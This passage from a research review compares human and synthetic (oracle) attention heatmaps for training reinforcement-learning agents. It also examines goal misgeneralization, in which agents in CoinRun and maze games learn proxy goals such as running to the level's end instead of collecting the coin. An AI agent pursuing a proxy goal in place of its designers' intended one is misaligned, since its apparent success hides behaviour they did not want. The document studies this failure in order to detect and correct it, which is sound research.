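Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied a related problem mathematically in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. A program that watches a person act and infers which reward they are pursuing needs a model of how people act for a given reward. The usual model assumes that people choose better actions more often. Hong and colleagues asked how much a small error in this model can distort the inferred reward.

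Hong and colleagues first show that a nearly accurate model of a person can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In any problem with continuous actions, for any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, they can construct a true human policy that is as close to the model as they like, yet makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters more than half the largest possible value. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. They consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person's habits don't depend on which of their actions somebody happened to record.

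Their second result rules out such constructions by assuming that both the model and the real person respond smoothly to changes in reward. (Formally, the probability of each action must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, with a constant c.) Raising the reward for chocolate, for instance, must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model.

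With c = 4 and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the inferred parameters are typically within about 0.1 of the true ones. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so the modeller has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the distance.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness assumption fails. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, even when they took the bias from real human demonstrations.

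*Human irrationality (2021)* found in simulations that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a bigger one further away. A program that assumes the person can see both infers that the distant reward isn't worth much more.

Neither paper covers heatmaps, and the bound doesn't carry over to an attention loss. Still, the divergence suggests a practical danger in building an oracle. The divergence becomes infinite if people sometimes do something that has zero probability under the model, and the bound then guarantees nothing. An oracle that highlights only relevant objects has zero probability of highlighting a distractor, but people planning a route through a maze did notice irrelevant obstacles. A small probability of highlighting the wrong thing makes such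 an oracle more realistic, even if the builder has to guess the figure.

### Human and synthetic judgments in games and simulated robots

Most direct comparisons between people and oracles concern verdicts or advice, not heatmaps. EXPAND's human trial used regions, but it changed both the trainer and the amount of feedback. *GazeAct* found recorded gaze better than predicted gaze, but a gaze predictor isn't an oracle with privileged information. The comparisons of verdicts and advice are still useful for seeing how a human trainer differs from a simulated one.

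In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents the way RLHF trains language models, except that people compared video clips 1 to 2 seconds long. Most of the human feedback came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The simulated stand-in for these people, called an oracle, always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

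On eight simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, with one exception. In the worst case, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 synthetic ones. On the exception, a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder.

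In seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels mostly did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because people made mistakes, different contractors judged differently, and they worked at an uneven pace, so that many labels came from the same stage of training.

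The results were different in two games. In Qbert, the agent failed to beat the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge. In Enduro, the racing game that Guan and colleagues also used, the agent did much better with human feedback than with the oracle's. The game rewards overtaking, which rarely happens by chance, so the oracle's feedback gave an untrained agent little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards passing a car.

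The failure in Qbert and the success in Enduro both depended on what people could see in a clip, and no setting for random errors would have predicted either. But each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average three or five runs, so a difference in one game could be luck. For two of the robot tasks, the feedback also came from one of the researchers.

### Why people beat the oracle in Pac-Man

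Yu and colleagues compared an oracle with ten volunteers in a small version of Pac-Man, played on a 5 × 5 grid with two pieces of food and one ghost. Each volunteer trained five agents. The oracle recommended whichever action was valued most by an agent that had already learned the game. Both gave their advice early in training. The oracle advised during the first 1% of the 30,000 episodes, and the volunteers aimed to give feedback on about 1% of all steps, so the amounts were similar but not exactly matched.

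The agents trained by people did better. Yu and colleagues looked into why and found that the oracle marked down all but one of the many ways to win. For instance, it rarely suggested moving towards the ghost, although people sometimes did so to reach the food sooner.

The feedback format made this worse. The recommended action got a reward of +10 and every other action got −10, so an equally good action received the same penalty as walking into the ghost. The explanation is convincing, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it separately. A test could use an oracle that approves every action whose value is close to the best. If that oracle matched the volunteers, the original oracle's narrowness was the problem.

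A heatmap oracle can easily have the same fault. Suppose a robot can reach around either side of a box, and the oracle highlights only the left gap because its own plan goes left. A policy that has learned to go right is then penalized for attending to the right gap, which it has to reach through. Two people might choose different sides, and their combined maps would mark both gaps.

### How much advice each side gave

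Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compared an oracle with a person as advisers on a map of a frozen lake. The agent has to cross a 12 × 12 grid without falling into a hole, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Before training starts, an adviser rates some cells from −2 (a hole) to +2 (the goal). The program uses these ratings to adjust the agent's starting policy, which would otherwise give each of the four directions a probability of 25%.

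A setting called uncertainty, u, determines how far the advice moves the policy. If the adviser marks a neighbouring cell as a hole, the probability of stepping into it drops from 25% to 0% at u = 0, 16% at u = 0.5 and about 22% at u = 0.8. In these comparisons the researchers set u themselves, so it doesn't measure how sure the person was.

The oracle rated either all 144 cells or only the 28 that were holes or the goal, about 20% of the map. The person chose which cells to rate, covering either 10% of the map (about 14 cells) or 5% (about 7). The table shows how many of 10,000 training episodes ended at the goal, averaged over 30 runs. Without advice, the agent reached the goal in 607 episodes on average.

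| u | Oracle, 100% of cells | Oracle, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) repeated the comparison in a new software framework. The agent without advice reached the goal 698 times.

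| u | Oracle, 100% of cells | Oracle, 20% | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

The first study concludes that human advisers are as effective as an idealised oracle, partly because the person with 14 cells did slightly better than the full oracle at u = 0.2. But in the second study, the full oracle was ahead of the person by more than 1,100 episodes at the same setting, and its lead was statistically significant at every u up to 0.4.

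In the second study, the smaller oracle rated 20% of the cells and the person only 10%, yet the oracle had no significant advantage at any setting above u = 0. The person could mark the cells that mattered most for the route, while most of the oracle's 28 ratings were for holes that the agent might never approach. But a program could also choose cells along the route. Testing an oracle limited to 14 well-chosen cells would show whether the person kept up with half as much advice because of human judgment or just because of a better rule for choosing cells.

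The significance tests also provide no evidence about people in general, because each human condition used one person's advice. In the second study, that person was one of the researchers and could see the whole map. The 30 runs repeated the agent's training with the same advice, so they show only how reliably that one set of ratings helps. A second person's ratings might have done much better or worse.

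The first study also had pairs of people give advice, each from a different corner of the map, and their advice counted for less on distant cells. With one person near the start and the other near the goal, the agent reached the goal 7,552 times when each advised on 10% of the cells and 5,544 times when each advised on 5%. Dagenais and David compare these figures with those for the oracle and the single person at whichever value of u matched best. Choosing u after seeing the results makes the agreement look closer than it is.

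### What an oracle leaves out

Krening (2018) points out in *Newtonian Action Advice* that an oracle can't get frustrated. A frustrated human trainer may stop early or never come back, so the agent gets less feedback than the experiment assumed. Krening's method takes spoken directions such as "right" and has the agent follow each one for a set number of steps. In a simulated rescue task, two well-chosen directions, each followed for five steps, were enough for the agent to finish in 10 steps in every episode.

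A different oracle made the same setting look bad. It had a direction ready for every square and gave one at a random 20% of steps. When the agent followed each direction for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but worse later, because it kept walking into walls and the oracle was slow to correct it. A person would have noticed and corrected it straight away. Krening writes that researchers who didn't understand this limitation might have rejected a useful setting.

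Krening gives three reasons to doubt that more elaborate oracles would solve the problem. People respond to the same agent differently, so a builder would need several oracles that contradict one another. An oracle can also provide feedback that no person would want or be able to give. Even a very elaborate oracle is unlikely to reproduce a person's frustration.

Krening had 24 people, none of them machine-learning experts, each train two agents, one with her method and one with Policy Shaping, an older method that learns from praise and criticism. They found her agent less frustrating and more intelligent. It also earned more reward and took less time to train, although the amount of feedback was statistically the same. Tests with the oracle had also shown her method learning better, but they could not measure frustration.

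The simulation also leaves out fatigue. In the Pac-Man study, training one agent took 1 to 1.5 hours, so a volunteer who trained five spent at least five hours. Yu and colleagues report only averages over all the runs, so readers can't tell whether the later runs went worse. A developer can simulate fatigue by raising the oracle's error rate from, say, 5% to 20% over half an hour, but those numbers would be guesses without recordings of tired people.

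People also change how they teach as the agent improves, but an oracle built from an expert, such as EXPAND's, doesn't. Someone drawing heatmaps for a driving agent might mark the lane edges at first and only the cars ahead once the agent can steer. A method that assumes the person follows one fixed rule could treat this change as noise.

Feedback needs to continue as the agent's behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected synthetic labels only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Yet Yu and colleagues found that advice concentrated in the early stages worked much better than advice spread evenly or given late. These results may be compatible, because the early advice in Pac-Man helped an agent that also received the game's own reward, while the Pong agent had no other source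 of information about its goal. A heatmap trainer who tires after 20 minutes may therefore do little harm if the agent can keep learning from reward, but more if later scenes look different.

### A protocol for a human check

The first step takes little effort and doesn't involve training an agent. Five people who did not help design the oracle mark the same 200 or so frames, taken from both early and late in training. The builder compares their maps with the oracle's, counts missed objects and false highlights, and measures displacement and delay. These figures can replace the guessed error rates in the simulation.

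The same frames show whether people's errors are shared. If each person independently overlooks the plate in 20% of frames, all five will overlook it in only about 0.03% of them, which is almost never in a set of 200. If all five overlook it in ten frames, the errors are clearly shared, and the simulation should include the kind of scene that causes them.

The builder then reruns the simulation with these error rates and writes down the predicted result before anyone trains an agent. This tests the oracle much better than explaining the result afterwards.

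Three tasks are a reasonable minimum for this comparison. One should be easy to mark, such as following a car. In the second, the relevant object should change partway through. The third should have more than one good solution, because the Pac-Man oracle failed on that kind of task. Testing only on easy tasks would probably make the oracle look more accurate than it is.

In a check with real people, the number of participants matters more than the number of training runs. Suppose the benefit of the maps varies between trainers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average benefit is then about 5.8 points with three trainers and about 2 with 24. If the check compares two training methods, each person should use both, in random order, as in Krening's experiment. If people with no background in machine learning will eventually train the agent, the participants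 should have none either.

An oracle that marks every frame has a large advantage over a person who marks 300, so the comparison needs a second oracle condition with the same amount of feedback. In imitation learning, the oracle can mark exactly the frames that each person marked. In reinforcement learning, the agents soon encounter different scenes, so the oracle can't mark the same frames, but it can give feedback at the same times. The builder should also record how long people take to give feedback. If the marking tool suggests regions, another condition should use those suggestions without human edits.

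The invented results below show how these conditions separate the effects.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No maps | 50% |
| Oracle, every frame | 70% |
| Oracle, same amount of feedback as people | 64% |
| People | 60% |

**The share of the gain that survives.** This is the human gain divided by the oracle's:

(60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.5.

Feedback from real people gives half the benefit of feedback from the oracle. Of the 10 points lost, 6 are lost because people give less feedback and 4 because their maps differ from the oracle's. A faster marking tool might recover some of the 6 points, while recovering the other 4 would need better instructions or a method that copes with human errors. The share of the benefit that remains can also exceed 1, which means that real people's feedback helps more than the stand-in's. In *GazeAct*, the share would be about 1.8 with the gaze predictor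 as the stand-in.

The estimated share is imprecise. If each success rate has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. If the oracle had gained only 4 points and people 2, the share would still be 0.5, but the interval would run from well below zero to well above 1. Reporting the two gains separately is better when the oracle gain is that small.

The builder should also compare each person's first and last maps for signs of fatigue, ask how frustrating the training was, and count those who stopped early. Excluding them from the average would overstate the benefit, because people are more likely to give up when training is going badly.

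## Which wrong goals a heatmap can correct

An agent can do well throughout training while pursuing the wrong goal, and a higher success rate in familiar scenes won't reveal this. Heatmaps might help, because a person who marks the traffic light, for example, adds information that the rewards and demonstrations leave out. Whether that information is enough to correct the agent depends on which wrong goal it has learned.

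### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

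Going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't separate the two goals, but a heatmap might. If the coin and the wall fall in different patches of the image and the map puts all its weight on the coin, the KL attention loss would penalise attention to the wall, so training would favour the coin. The map would also need some weight on the enemies, or the penalty would discourage the agent from watching for them.

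A coarse map loses this advantage. In an image 64 pixels wide, divided into an 8 × 8 grid, a 5-pixel-wide coin that touches the wall shares a patch with it unless a patch border falls exactly between them. A policy can match the map by attending to that shared patch and still use only the wall. Blurring the map increases the overlap. If the blob is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, a wall pixel 5 pixels from the coin's centre still gets 61% of the peak weight. Finer patches help only partly in a convolutional network, because each cell of the last layer responds to a much wider area than its own patch.

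Even a precise heatmap might fail, because the agent's goal may not correspond to any region of the image. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent with a wall that it could walk through. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but theirs kept going right all 114 times. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, however, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and this estimate hardly changed when a coin was visible. A heatmap marking the coin would penalise attention to the wall, which might correct the critic. But an agent can attend to the coin and still follow the rule "keep moving right". *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiments, notes that this rule is a simple pattern of action with no matching feature in the image.

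Changing the training levels worked well. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents ran past it far less often. In a related maze task, where the agent had to find cheese in a corner, agents kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. A designer who controls the levels should probably try varying them before drawing any heatmaps. Heatmaps make more sense for recorded demonstrations, which the designer can't rearrange.

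### Yellow or line?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the designer wanted a line, the agent had learned the wrong goal, and a heatmap over the yellow line would not have prevented that.

Suppose one policy detects yellow and another detects lines. In training, both put all their attention on the yellow line and reach it every time. Their main losses and attention maps are the same, so their total losses are equal whatever the penalty weight λ. A more accurate map would not help, because it would still show only where the object is, not which of its properties matters.

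Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even "yellow" was too simple a description of what the agents had learned. They trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze with objects in pure colours. The network receives three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, an agent could find the yellow line by any of these rules:

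| What the agent detects | Yellow line (training) | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the red channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anything in the green channel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red and green together | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A line of any colour | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All four rules work in every training maze, and the same heatmap is consistent with all of them. A heatmap has a single weight per pixel, so it can't distinguish between the colour channels.

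Agents whose training differed only in the random seed could learn different rules. Given a yellow gem and a green line, some preferred the gem and others the line. An agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel explains much but not all of the apparent preference for colour. If a builder trains one agent with a heatmap and it chooses the line, the builder therefore can't credit the heatmap, because an agent trained without one might have made the same choice under another seed.

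*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite overall result in a different maze, where shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Designers evidently can't count on agents having a fixed preference. Brown and Young also trained agents on one target and then on another, and found that features of the old target still attracted them. Adding heatmaps late in training might likewise leave an earlier wrong goal partly in place.

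The heatmap would be more informative if the training scenes included the right contrasts. For example, if a maze contains both a yellow line and a yellow gem and the map marks only the line, a policy that detects yellow no longer matches the map. But in reinforcement learning the gem would also earn no reward, so the reward would already distinguish it from the line. The map might speed up learning, but it would no longer be the only evidence of the goal.

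Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, make the same argument about image classifiers. In one example, each handwritten digit has its own colour in the training images. A network classified 100% of those correctly but only 23% of the test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the nines' colour, its heatmap still covered the zero, so a person could only have confirmed that it was looking in the right place. The paper instead describes a scene as a list of objects with properties, so that a person can tell the model to ignore colour. This requires a system that can identify the relevant properties, which is much easier for coloured blocks than for a busy street.

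A map also leaves out what an object is for. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A sensible map would mark both the keys and the chests, so it would not discourage the agent from collecting keys for their own sake. A map could have discouraged a different mistake, in which the agent sometimes tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

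In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent has to reach and cover a goal block. The network receives one image from before each move and one from after it. The true reward depends on both, because the first shows where the block is, but the saliency map showed that the network relied mainly on the second. This led them to guess what the network had learned, and they tested the guess by editing the images. When they removed the block, the network predicted a reward of nearly 1. It had learned to predict a reward whenever no block was visible, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Agents trained on these predictions still reached the goal, even in a version with two blocks. However, Michaud and colleagues point out that if some object in the grid made all the blocks disappear,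 such an agent would head for that object.

### A misleading cue with its own place on the screen

Heatmaps are much more likely to correct a wrong goal when the misleading cue and the right one are in different places, as with the dashboard indicator and the traffic light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL on this kind of causal confusion in 15 Atari games. They made a confounded version of each game by adding an indicator of the previous action to the training images. Players often repeat an action, so an agent can predict many of the recorded actions by copying the indicator, without learning to play.

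GABRIL's attention loss is the squared difference between the gaze map and the network's own activation map. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight agents for each game and method and tested each agent with 100 random seeds. The table shows the average improvement in score over plain cloning.

| Method | Ordinary games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gaze alongside the action (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
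| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Hiding random objects, no gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

The comparison with OREO is the most informative. OREO, which uses no gaze data, did as well as GABRIL in the ordinary games but much worse once the indicator was there. This would be expected if gaze steered GABRIL's agents away from the indicator.

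Averaged over the 15 games, though, the indicator still cut GABRIL's score by about 22%, compared with about 30% for plain cloning, so gaze prevented only about a quarter of the loss. The results varied a lot by game. In Asterix, gaze reduced the loss from 20% to 2%, but in Demon Attack both methods lost more than 60%.

GABRIL also did best in the driving simulator CARLA, where it improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones, but each method had only one trained agent. Synthetic maps may be able to replace recorded gaze, since those in *AutoFocus-IL* did about as well in the same simulator.

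Banayeeanzade and colleagues report no results with uniform or shuffled maps, so regularization may explain some of the gain. They also don't say whether the players could see the indicator. If they added it to the recordings afterwards, it could not have distracted the players, whereas a real driver may well glance at a light on the dashboard.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that an agent will ignore misleading cues under two conditions. Changing the cues must not change where people look, and the gaze map alone must be enough to reconstruct the network's representation of the image. Everything the policy uses then comes from a map that doesn't depend on the cues, so its actions can't depend on them either. They acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice, because an agent needs to know more than where a person looked. In the maze, for example, a person who wants the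 line would look at it whatever its colour, but the network's representation still includes the colour, and the policy can use it.

GABRIL isn't designed for misleading cues that are spread over time. If a paddle moved up between the last two frames, the player will probably move it up again, so an agent can learn to repeat the movement instead of following the ball. The agent can infer the previous action from the paddle's position, which any sensible heatmap would mark.

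### Attention to the right objects for the wrong reason

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found trained agents using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Heatmaps of trained agents don't reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that is playing properly. EXPAND's hand-coded rules for Pong mark the same three objects, so they wouldn't discourage the shortcut. Leaving the opponent's paddle out of the map might, but someone would first have to suspect that the agent was misusing it.

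Blüml and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by making 15 games easier, with one change to each. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still while the ball travels towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped the cars. About 130 people, who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes, did better on average in the easier versions of 13 games. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the standard training methods, lost more than half their performance in ten.

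Some of the other agents received information only about the game's objects. One such method, OCCAM, masks out the background, much as a perfect oracle's mask would. The object-based agents coped well with changes of colour, but their scores dropped sharply after most changes to how the game worked. Restricting an agent to the right objects evidently doesn't ensure that it learns the right relations between them.

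These results are better evidence about shortcuts than about goals. An agent that misses the ball when the opponent stands still has lost a skill, and may not be competently pursuing another goal. None of the agents had trained with an attention loss, so such a loss might have helped.

A builder can't settle the matter by inspecting the trained agent's heatmap. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 published claims that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested claims of their own. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, including fixing it and replacing it with random numbers. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed.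 The map showed that the score affected the agent but was a poor guide to how.

In CoinRun, heatmaps also failed to reveal an agent's goal. jbkjr and Langosco tested an agent from an earlier study whose heatmaps appeared to show that it valued the coin. When they moved the coin, that agent ignored it too. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier study, commented that the test used a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change. But he agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

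### The designer already knows the goal

An oracle can mark the coin only because its designer has decided that the coin is the goal. This makes experiments with oracles somewhat circular as evidence about wrong goals, because the program supplies knowledge that the agent's supervisors are supposed to lack. One real advantage is that the designer doesn't have to foresee the wall, since a heatmap that marks the coin discourages attention to everything else. But the designer still has to turn the intended goal into a rule that covers every frame, and someone who can do that can often write a reward or rearrange the levels instead.

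Many real supervisors can't specify the goal so precisely. A person who wants a robot to tidy a room may find it hard to say what counts as tidy, let alone which pixels show it. Michaud and colleagues similarly note that learned rewards are useful exactly when nobody can write the true reward by hand. A successful experiment with an oracle shows that the agent can use correct maps, but not that people could provide them.

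This objection applies less to recorded gaze. An experienced driver may look at the right things without being able to list them, so the recording can contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. A gaze predictor or a vision-language model can reproduce some of this knowledge, but probably only for tasks similar to those in its training data. For an unfamiliar task, the builder would still need someone to judge whether the model's maps were right.

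In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't use heatmaps. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong goal lead to different behaviour in only 1% of the training levels, scores run from 0 to 1, and training gets within 0.02 of the best possible average score. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may well produce that agent. In their method, a second program searches for levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. If the agent ignores the coin, those will be levels with the coin far from the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.02 of the optimum for this kind of training is also within 0.02 of the best possible average score on any mix of the levels. Current methods don't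 always find such an agent, but the methods they tested were more robust than ordinary training.

The designer has to be able to train the agent on levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and needs a reliable reward for those levels. So this method also depends on knowing the intended goal, though the designer doesn't need to identify the wrong one in advance. Heatmaps would be most valuable where no such levels are available, because more training with the reward can't correct the agent there.

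No published experiment appears to have trained agents with synthetic heatmaps and then checked their goals on a task such as CoinRun with the coin moved. One of the closest methods, from *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), masks the image with the agent's own saliency map and penalises the agent if this changes its estimates of how good each action is. If an agent relies on the wall, its own map will mark the wall, so there is no outside information to correct it.

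A direct test would take little computing time, because one training run in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor. A researcher could train 100 agents with a map over the yellow line and 100 with shuffled maps, then offer each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. If a map can't separate colour from shape, agents trained with the correct maps should choose the red line no more often than those trained with shuffled maps.

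In CoinRun, a sharp heatmap on the coin might work. Testing it requires comparison agents with no heatmap and others with a heatmap on the wall, plus an estimate of how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. In the maze, agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the goal, so reaching an object that often is not evidence that an agent has learned to seek it.
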